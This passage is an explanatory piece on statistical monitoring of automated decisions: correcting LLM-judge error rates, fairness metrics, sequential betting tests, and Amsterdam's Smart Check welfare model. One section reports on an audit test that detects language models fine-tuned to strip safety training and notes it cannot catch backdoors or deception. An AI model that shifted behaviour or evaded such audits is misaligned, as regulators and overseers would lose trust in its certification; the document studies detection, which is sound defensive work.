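In the example, this is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the observed rate, then divides by the true alarm rate minus the false alarm rate.

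Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that it still works if the true rate changes. If the assistant starts making ten times as many promises, the corrected estimate will reflect the increase. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same.

That assumption can easily fail when the context changes. A judge might misclassify polite phrases as promises slightly more often in Welsh than in English. The table shows what happens if the true rate is 0.1% everywhere but the bank always uses the English specificity of 99%.

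| Actual specificity | Alarms per 100,000 conversations | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 879 | −0.15% |
| 99.0% | 1,079 | 0.10% |
| 98.5% | 1,579 | 0.73% |

A difference of half a percentage point makes the assistant look seven times worse than it is. If the judge is slightly better than the bank thinks, the estimate is negative, which the true value cannot be.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. The language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions, but one judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model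 gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

The divisor *Se* + *Sp* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, explains much of this. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers, and *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system being compared and the difference between them, and weakening the claim if *J* is low or the difference is large. This check would not protect the bank, however, because in the Welsh example *J* falls only from 0.79 to 0.785 while the estimate is wrong by a factor of seven. When violations are rare, evaluators need to compare the false alarm rates themselves.

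### Validating a judge in each context

To measure the judge's error rates, the bank needs conversations labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. It needs a separate set for each context in which it wants to use the results, such as a language or product. Artificial conversations are a poor substitute for real ones. When Pitis and colleagues trained their verifier for the insurance calls, its performance on artificial calls levelled off after about three rounds of training, while its accuracy on real calls kept improving.

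The labelled sets would have to be very large when violations are rare. Suppose staff label 200 compliant conversations and the judge wrongly flags two. The best estimate of its false alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which is wide enough that all 1,079 alarms could be false. The bank would have to label about 150,000 conversations, more than the assistant has in a month, to estimate the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

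Having people check the alarms takes much less work. If they confirm 80 of the 1,079, the bank no longer needs the false alarm rate and can estimate the month's violations by dividing 80 by the judge's sensitivity of 80%, which gives 100. It still has to measure the sensitivity, which requires a set of known violations. If the judge catches 80 out of 100 of these, its true sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%, which puts the monthly total between about 92 and 113. Finding 100 real violations is difficult. If staff write examples instead, they may produce blatant promises that are easier to catch than real ones, and the bank will then underestimate the number it misses.

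When violations are common, people may be able to estimate their rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. On data where users had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, direct estimation was more precise than using any of the seven corrected judges, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of questions, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini, once corrected, was more precise than direct estimation.

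The bank also has to repeat some of this work when it replaces the judge or the chat assistant. It can test a new judge on the conversations that people have already labelled, but a new assistant requires new labels, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new assistant's replies.

### When people disagree

All of this treats the human label as the truth, but people often disagree, sometimes because they lack information. Pitis and colleagues labelled 75 examples from their test on regulations, and any two of them chose the same verdict, out of three, only 65% to 73% of the time. Many of the disputes were about whether a regulation applied. When the researchers relabelled 35 of the disputed examples with the conditions for each rule written out, most of the disagreement disappeared. A bank whose reviewers disagree should therefore first check whether the criterion is missing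 something.

Other disagreements remain no matter how clear the rule is. One customer may find "As I already explained" disrespectful, and another may not. The usual practice is to take the reviewers' majority vote and pick the judge that agrees with it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can select the wrong judge, because a reviewer who thinks both answers are reasonable still has to choose one, and people and language models may make that choice differently.

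The researchers tested five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The answer "not toxic" also covered people who found it hard to say, so the researchers had to assume how many of them would have accepted "toxic" as well. If they assumed 20% or fewer, the usual method picked the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they assumed 30%, Claude matched people's decisions about which comments to allow 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The researchers could not tell from the original ratings which assumption was right.

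Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting reviewers mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. But one rating with a "maybe" option worked as well as three without it.

The bank then has to decide how much disagreement counts as a violation. A reply could fail the respect test if at least 30% of reviewers consider "disrespectful" a reasonable description. With a 50% cut-off, a reply that offends most older customers but few others would pass if older customers are a minority of the reviewers. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off a policy determination, so the test's specification should include it, along with the group from which the bank draws its reviewers.

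## Testing rates over many decisions

A single refusal cannot show that a bank favours men over women, even if every label is correct, because this kind of unfairness appears only in rates. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that interviews three candidates from each of two groups and hires one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates differ by a third, but one different decision would have made them equal. If the rates still differed by a third after 1,000 candidates, that would suggest bias.

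### Which rates to compare

Suppose a city uses a program to flag benefit claims for investigation. During a trial, inspectors check every claim, flagged or not, so the city knows which claims are incorrect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 300 | 100 |
| Incorrect claims that the program flags | 180 | 60 |
| Correct claims that the program flags | 70 | 90 |
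| **Selection rate** (flagged claims / all claims) | 25% | 15% |
| **True positive rate** (flagged incorrect claims / all incorrect claims) | 60% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** (flagged correct claims / all correct claims) | 10% | 10% |
| **False discovery rate** (flagged correct claims / all flagged claims) | 28% | 60% |
| **False positives as a share of the group** (flagged correct claims / all claims) | 7% | 9% |

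Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The program satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it selects group A more often, and a larger share of group B is investigated despite making correct claims. The measures give different results because incorrect claims are three times as common in group A.

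Each measure corresponds to a different complaint. Someone who filled in the form correctly would care about the false positive rate, while someone who receives a letter from an inspector might ask how often such letters are mistaken, which is the false discovery rate. Once the trial ends and inspectors check only flagged claims, the city can no longer calculate the true and false positive rates, but it can still calculate the other three measures.

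The city must also decide whether to subtract the two rates or divide them. Henzinger and colleagues call the ratio of two selection rates "disparate impact". If a program flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 2.

Many of these measures have the same mathematical form, as Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) show in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. They require two averages to be equal:

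E[decision | condition 0] = E[decision | condition 1]

This is demographic parity if the conditions specify only the group, and equal opportunity if they also specify that the claim is incorrect. The conditions can also include a factor that the organisation considers legitimate. For example, a bank can compare men and women within the same income band. The false discovery rate also fits this form if the average is over the outcomes of flagged claims instead of over decisions. One statistical method can therefore test all of them.

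### Tracking a rate with FairMon

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool for writing such tests and plotting the results while a system runs. A FairMon specification describes streams, which are sequences of values that grow as new data arrive, and triggers, which raise a warning when a condition becomes true. For the bank, let *a* be true when it approves an application and *g* be true when the applicant is a woman. The test of demographic parity then takes one line:

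`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

The monitor counts applications and approvals in each group, divides to get the two approval rates, and issues a warning if they differ by more than ε. The bank's limit of 10 percentage points corresponds to ε = 0.1. A new application changes at most two of the counts, so the update is quick.

This version uses the full history. The bank can add a duration to each estimate, such as `over: 30d`, to use a sliding window of the last 30 days instead. Suppose the bank has approved 60% of 5,000 men and 60% of 5,000 women when its approval rate for women falls to 45%. After another 500 applicants from each group, the gap is only 1.4 percentage points over the full history, but about 15 over the latest 500 of each. But a window can also be too short. With 50 men and 50 women, a bank that approves both groups at the same rate of 60% will show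 a gap of more than 10 points about a quarter of the time.

FairMon can also smooth an estimate when there are few data, by adding *k* imaginary applicants with an approval rate of *p*:

(approvals + *k* × *p*) / (applicants + *k*)

With *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, smoothing reduces the gap in the hiring example from 33 points to 8 after six candidates, but leaves it at 33 after 1,000. Smoothing makes early false alarms less likely but delays detection of a real gap, so the bank should choose *k* and *p* before it sees any results.

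Measures that depend on outcomes need longer specifications. To monitor true positive rates in the COMPAS data, FairMon has to store each defendant's score and group for two years and check whether the defendant reoffends in that time. Special operators for probabilities cut this specification from 30 lines to 13, which makes it easier for others to check.

Baumeister and colleagues also applied the tool to current data, calculating how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically on each day of December 2025. The data came from a public database of the reasons that EU law requires very large online platforms to give for their content moderation decisions. For Italian and English content, the share was consistently above 90%. For German content it varied widely and was often below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%.

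They suggest that the differences may reflect a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages. Such a shortage is hard to believe for English, and the weekend pattern in German suggests a simpler explanation, that the people who review German content work Monday to Friday. The data don't show which explanation is right, or whether the automated decisions were worse, so the finding is a difference in procedure and not yet evidence of harm. The length of the window still matters, because a seven-day window would have averaged out the weekend pattern.

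### Why daily significance tests cause false alarms

FairMon's trigger compares an estimated gap with a limit without allowing for chance. The usual way to do that is a significance test. The bank assumes that the true approval rates are equal and calculates the probability that a gap at least as large as the one it found would occur by chance. If that probability is less than 5%, it concludes that the rates differ. A fair bank that runs this test once has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

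A monitor repeats the test, and the chances add up. If a fair bank tests each day's applications separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

If the bank instead tests all the applications so far, each day's result is similar to the previous day's, so the risk grows more slowly. The risk is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred, and it still approaches 100% if the bank never stops testing.

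Chugg and colleagues measured the effect on real data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. They repeated an ordinary test after every batch of decisions without correcting for the repetition, and in some cases more than half of the runs on a fair model ended in a false alarm. A simple correction is to halve the permitted false alarm rate with each batch, starting at 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, so that the total stays below 5%. But by the tenth batch the permitted rate is only 0.005%, so the test can take a long time to detect real unfairness.

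Confidence intervals have the same problem. Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a monitor can give. A *pointwise* 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value on any particular day, but if the monitor runs forever, it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A *uniform* 95% interval has a 95% chance of being right on every day at once. For a constant approval rate, after *t* decisions and with a permitted error δ, the two margins are

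pointwise: √( ln(2/δ) / (2*t*) )

uniform: √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(*t*) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / *t* )

| Decisions | Pointwise 95% margin | Uniform 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±28.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

The uniform margin is a little over twice as wide as the pointwise one and needs about five times as many decisions to become equally narrow. Estimating a gap to within 10 points on one chosen day takes 740 applicants from each group, while the uniform formula that Henzinger and colleagues give requires about 3,700. A bank can use the pointwise interval if it publishes one figure a year, but it needs the uniform interval if it may suspend its system on any day the interval looks bad.

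### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues use a method that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. Imagine a sceptic who thinks the bank favours men and bets on its decisions. She starts with a wealth of 1. The bank's decisions arrive in pairs, one for a man and one for a woman. Before each pair, she chooses a number λ between −1 and 1, and the pair then changes her wealth from *W*ₜ₋₁ to

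*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(*X*ₜ − *Y*ₜ))

where *X*ₜ is 1 if the man gets a loan and 0 if he does not, and *Y*ₜ is the same for the woman. With λ = 0.4, her wealth might develop like this:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.6 | 1.18 |
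| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.65 |

If the approval rates are equal, *X*ₜ − *Y*ₜ is zero on average, so the multiplier is 1 on average whatever λ she picks, and she cannot expect to make money. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rates are not equal. The monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

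The guarantee comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1 and never goes below zero, Ville's inequality gives

P(*W*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops playing as soon as she has 20. Every bet is fair, so her average wealth when she stops can't be more than 1. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, that chance alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit applies to the whole game, so the bank can check her wealth every day, or after every pair, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

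The speed of detection depends on the gap. Suppose the bank approves 70% of men and 50% of women. In 35% of pairs (0.7 × 0.5), only the man gets a loan, and in 15% (0.3 × 0.5) only the woman does. The other half of the pairs leave her wealth unchanged. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and the average gain in the logarithm per pair is

0.35 ln(1 + λ) + 0.15 ln(1 − λ)

The average gain in the natural logarithm of her wealth per pair is largest when 0.35/(1 + λ) = 0.15/(1 − λ), which gives λ = 0.4 and a gain of 0.0411. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 3.00/0.0411 = 73 pairs.

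If the rates are 55% and 50%, the best fixed bet is λ = 0.1, the average gain is 0.0025, and she needs about 1,200 pairs. Detecting a gap a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many pairs.

The sceptic doesn't know the rates in advance, so she can't calculate the best λ. Chugg and colleagues start with λ = 0 and adjust it after each pair based on earlier results, always keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. If women have the higher approval rate, λ becomes negative and the same game detects the gap. They prove that this strategy eventually detects any constant gap, but their proof gives only a very loose limit on how long this takes, just under 23,000 pairs for the gap between 70% and 50%. In their experiments, betting almost always detected unfair models sooner than repeated ordinary tests with the same false alarm rate.

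The paper also offers a way to make an audit that ends early slightly more likely to detect a problem. If the sceptic's wealth has not reached 20 when the audit's budget runs out, the auditor draws a single random number *U* between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if that wealth is at least 20*U*. A final wealth of 8 would lead to an alarm 40% of the time. This is mathematically valid, but a bank would have trouble explaining to a regulator why it had used a random draw to help settle a discrimination question.

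Real applicants do not arrive in pairs, so the sceptic can wait until she has at least one new decision from each group, then bet using the average of the decisions that have built up in the larger group. The smaller group then limits how fast evidence accumulates. If women make up 10% of applicants, 73 bets require about 730 applications.

Auditors' records may also over-represent some people, for instance because the auditors mostly inspected branches in one region. The method can correct for this with the same inverse weighting it uses for targeted samples, if the auditors know how likely they were to select each decision. Chugg and colleagues tried three uneven ways of sampling insurance customers by region. Detection took longer than with uniform sampling, but the false alarm rate stayed within its limit.

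### Allowing small differences

A test for exactly equal rates will eventually raise an alarm about a difference too small to matter. If the bank approves 50.5% of men and 50% of women, the sceptic needs about 120,000 pairs to reach 20, and a large lender will process that many.

The bank's actual limit is a gap of 10 percentage points, so the test should allow gaps up to ε = 0.1. To do this, the sceptic plays two games. In one she bets that the men's rate is more than 10 points higher, and in the other that the women's rate is. The multipliers are

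1 + λ(*X*ₜ − *Y*ₜ − ε) and 1 + λ(*Y*ₜ − *X*ₜ − ε)

She has two chances to win, so the alarm threshold for each game doubles to 2/α, or 40. If the true gap is at most 10 points, neither game favours her, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

With approval rates of 70% and 50%, the best fixed bet is now about 0.21, and she needs about 350 pairs instead of 73. The test takes longer when the gap is only slightly above the tolerance, so a gap of 11 points would take far longer to detect. That is usually acceptable, since a bank one point over its limit is probably doing less harm than one ten points over.

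### Comparing a language model with an earlier version

The same method can test whether a language model has changed. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Richter, He and colleagues (2024) consider a regulator that has certified a model and wants to know whether the version now in use still behaves the same way. The regulator can use the model but cannot see its internal workings.

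The test sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to tell the versions apart, then bets on the next ones. If φ is the network's function and *b* and *b′* are the scores of the old and new answers, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / exp(ε)

Dividing by exp(ε) makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so wealth tends to grow only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance ε. The network uses the whole distribution of scores, so it can detect a model that has become very polite but occasionally very rude, even if its average score is unchanged.

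Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families, to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With no tolerance, α = 5% and up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected almost 80% of the Llama versions, even among those closest to the original. It needed fewer answers to detect versions that had changed more. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

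Llama 3 became more toxic after training on each of five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as writing descriptions of computer code. One of the five resulting versions was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With a tolerance equal to the effect of changing the model's sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time.

At two other tolerance settings, the test wrongly flagged one version in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%). This is weak evidence against the guarantee, because a test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. (The paper's figure of 8.6% is the chance of exactly three.) Some of these alarms may also have been correct, since the researchers had to estimate the true distance between the versions.

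Another experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model that translates much better. The tolerance was set to the amount of change that a better prompt would cause, and the test detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 answers. The models did differ, but the change was an improvement. A model that has always been toxic will pass as long as it does not change. A company can use the test to decide when to repeat its value-based tests, but not as a replacement for them.

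It also needs a reliable scoring program, which does not yet exist for behaviour such as deception. It is not designed to detect a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. How to set tolerances for several behaviours at once is an open problem.

### Checking one rate against a limit

Many requirements concern one rate and have no second group. The bank might require that at most 2% of its assistant's replies fail the respect test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, adapt the betting method to this case. Let *z*ₜ be 1 if reply *t* fails and 0 if it passes, and let ε now be the limit of 2%. The multiplier is

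1 + λ(*z*ₜ − ε)

With λ = 1.02, each failure doubles the wealth and each pass reduces it by about 2%. If the true failure rate is 4%, this value of λ is the best fixed bet, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 380 replies.

As long as the expected loss never exceeds the limit, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm stays below the chosen level. This holds if the loss *z*ₜ is always between 0 and 1 and the monitor receives it after each decision. The decisions don't have to be independent, and the inputs may change suddenly or gradually. For the bank, the hardest assumption to meet is that a person or automated system correctly labels every reply the monitor uses.

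Timans and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers shown increasingly unfamiliar pictures, on satellite images spanning 16 years, and on readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. They compared it with a monitor that raises an alarm when the average loss so far exceeds the limit. That monitor tracked the true risk well in the image experiment but raised many false alarms. The betting monitors kept their guarantee but were slower to raise an alarm. Among the betting monitors, the version that multiplies wealth was faster than one that adds up the losses.

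### Detecting a change late

A betting monitor can be slow to detect a change in a system that has behaved well for a long time. Suppose the bank approves 50% of both men and women, and the sceptic keeps betting λ = 0.4. Her wealth typically falls to about 0.013 after 100 pairs. If the men's approval rate then rises to 70%, she needs about 180 more pairs to reach 20, compared with 73 if she had just started. If the rise came after 1,000 fair pairs, she would need about 1,130 more.

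Chugg and colleagues' adaptive strategy loses much less because it bets little while the groups look alike. Timans and colleagues also find that the possible delay grows with the time before the change. They suggest a sliding window that discards old observations, which makes the monitor react faster but increases the chance of a false alarm.

Another option is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a method from industrial quality control. It adds up evidence of a problem but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long good period can't offset later evidence of a problem. Its guarantee is weaker, because a CUSUM monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Users instead choose the average time before a false alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences between patient groups in medical risk models and reports both this average and the detection delay,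 but describes the work as an initial probe and not a validated tool.

An organisation also needs to decide whether to test past or present fairness. Cano and colleagues treat each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias can change, and they distinguish three kinds of fairness. For the bank, *outcome fairness* concerns its decisions so far, *bias fairness* concerns the average of the underlying approval probabilities over that time, and *current fairness* concerns the probability that applies today. A bank that corrected a faulty model last week may have good current fairness and poor outcome fairness. Current fairness matters for deciding whether to keep the system running, and outcome fairness matters for deciding whether to compensate customers.

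What a monitor can estimate depends on how the probabilities change.

| Assumption | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The rate of past outcomes only |
| The probability stays constant | All three quantities, now and in the future |
| It moves among a few unknown values, and the monitor sees which one applies | All three, over a limited future period |
| It moves among a few unknown values, and the monitor cannot see which one applies | The long-run rate, very slowly |
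| It changes by a known amount after each decision | Bias fairness and current fairness, now |

The last row might describe a bank that lowers a group's approval probability slightly after each loan to stay within a budget. The monitor subtracts the known changes, estimates the starting probability from what remains, and adds the changes back to get the current probability. This works only if someone knows the exact rule for the changes, and nobody outside the company would know it after an unannounced software update.

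### Running many tests at once

False alarms become more likely when a bank tests several values, for many groups, in every region where it operates, just as they do when a judge checks many criteria. With 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair bank has a 92% chance of at least one.

The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. Each of the 50 tests gets 0.1%, which raises its alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000. When the gap is real, wealth grows exponentially, so the number of pairs needed rises much less than the threshold does. With approval rates of 70% and 50%, reaching 1,000 takes about 168 pairs, compared with 73 to reach 20.

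To compare several groups, Chugg and colleagues put them in a fixed order and test only neighbours. If any two groups have different rates, at least one pair of neighbours must also differ. Five ethnic groups therefore need four tests, each with a threshold of 80, instead of ten with a threshold of 200.

Comparing only neighbouring groups is not enough once the test allows small differences. If three groups have approval rates of 50%, 58% and 66%, neighbouring groups differ by 8 points and pass a 10-point limit, but the first and third differ by 16 points and fail. A bank that allows such a margin therefore has to test every pair.

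The division must also cover choices people make after seeing the results. Timans and colleagues run a separate test for each possible setting of a system, such as how suspicious an input must look before the system rejects it. Their guarantee applies to each setting over time, but it does not cover an engineer who keeps switching to whichever setting has not yet raised an alarm. If a reviewer dismisses an alarm as false and restarts the game with a wealth of 1, the new game has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the bank should record every restart.

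### What the absence of an alarm means

A monitor may raise no alarm because the system is fair or because it has not collected enough evidence. Suppose the bank requires equal approval rates, approves 55% of men and 50% of women, and handles 500 pairs a year. It will typically break its own rule for more than two years before the sceptic's wealth reaches 20. During that time the monitor should report "undecided", because "satisfied" would be false.

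A uniform confidence interval can give all three verdicts. With a limit of 10 points on the gap, the monitor reports "violated" if the whole interval lies outside the limit, "satisfied" if the whole interval lies inside it, and "undecided" otherwise. The formula of Henzinger and colleagues implies that a bank with no true gap would need about 3,700 applicants from each group to reach "satisfied". A bank with a true gap of 5 points would need about 15,300, because its interval must be narrower to fit inside the limit.

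For a single rate, the bank can reverse the bet, so that the sceptic bets that the assistant complies and her multiplier becomes 1 + λ(ε − *z*ₜ). With a limit of 2% and λ = 0.51, each pass raises her wealth by about 1% and each failure halves it. If the true failure rate is 1%, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 960 replies, which gives the bank positive evidence that the rate is below 2%.

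Timans and colleagues point out that a finding of compliance holds only while the data keep coming from the same source in the same way. If the customers or the model change, the earlier evidence no longer applies, so a bank that replaces its language model has to start collecting evidence again from the new model's first reply. An alarm remains valid evidence that the system exceeded its limit at some point, whatever happens later.

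## How results differ between contexts

A system can stay within its failure limit overall but exceed it in one of the settings where people use it. Suppose the bank's chat assistant may fail the respect test in at most 2% of its replies. In one month it sends 9,000 replies about ordinary account questions, of which 1% fail, and 1,000 replies to customers who have missed a payment, of which 8% fail. The total is 90 + 80 = 170 failures in 10,000 replies, or 1.7%, so the assistant passes, even though its replies to customers who have missed a payment fail at four times the allowed rate.

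Collecting more data would not reveal the problem, because the true overall rate is 1.7%. A betting monitor run only on the arrears replies would typically detect the 8% rate after about 60 of them.

### Choosing the subgroups

Totals can also give the wrong impression of a trend. In the table, the assistant gets worse in both kinds of conversation, but its overall result improves because fewer customers are in arrears.

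| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 70% of replies, 1.0% fail | 90% of replies, 1.2% fail |
| Missed payments | 30% of replies, 8.0% fail | 10% of replies, 9.0% fail |
| All replies | 3.1% fail | 2.0% fail |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) concludes from it that an evaluator's choice of subgroups can determine the result of an assessment, because it determines which differences are visible. Google Play's moderation figures, for example, showed a difference between languages that a single European average would have hidden.

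The bank therefore needs to choose its subgroups carefully and, like the rest of the test, before it sees the results. Good candidates are groups that a failure would harm more, groups that the law protects, and settings that were rare in the development data.

Dividing users into smaller groups requires more data. Two sexes, five age bands, six regions and two languages make 120 groups, so 10,000 replies give an average of 83 per group. By the 3/*n* rule, 83 replies without a failure show only that a group's failure rate is below about 3.6%. The bank would need 149 clean replies to show that the rate is below 2%, and a group with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of producing them. Dividing the permitted error among 120 tests also raises each betting monitor's threshold from 20 to 2,400, so each monitor typically needs about 150 replies to detect an 8% failure rate.

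After one quarter, the justified verdict for most of the 120 groups is therefore "undecided". The bank can use a longer time window or have reviewers read extra replies from the small groups. Merging groups would produce a verdict sooner, but it could hide the arrears problem again.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam encountered several of these difficulties with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports, from a city official's figures, that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It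 wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor match for the people it would screen. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation that analysed the model, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

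Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch public register of algorithms, explains that when an application was flagged, an enforcement officer first checked whether it was worth investigating, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision.

The city's fairness test compared false positives as a share of everyone in each group. The city chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It could also keep calculating the measure in live use, even though nobody then investigates the applicants the model does not flag.

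The people the system would screen had a more basic objection. In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer variables and excluded age. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) calls the council's input valuable. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to discontinue the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. No result on the fairness test could have resolved this objection, because the council was disputing whether the city should score applicants at all.

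### Four measures of the first model

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

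| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged / all applicants) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged / all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged / applicants who did not need investigation) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged / flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

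Two of the measures are related through the share *b* of a group that really needs investigation:

false positive share = (1 − *b*) × false positive rate

Solving for *b* gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Both are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, which suggests that the table covers a set of cases with unusually many problems. The difference between the groups also limits what the city's test could achieve. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the Dutch figure, the non-Dutch false positive rate would be 13.70 / 0.403 = 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would pass the city's fairness test, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it would still flag non-Dutch people about a third more often than Dutch people.

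Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that when groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure always increases it on another. By its own figures, a model that made no mistakes would have no false positives in either group and would select 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants, a smaller gap than the first model's. The equation does rule out a model that wrongly flags some people and still equalises both the false positive share and the false positive rate. A developer who can't make the model much more accurate will often have to accept a worse result on one measure to improve another, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

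### The reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among those who had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and needing investigation, so facts correlated with nationality became less useful for the model's predictions.

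When the city repeated its test, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. The city didn't try to correct other disparities, and the one affecting men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially, as had a gap between full-time parents and people without children that the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes.

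In internal tests, the city's model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its entry in the register, it also treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though the register gives April to July. It covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

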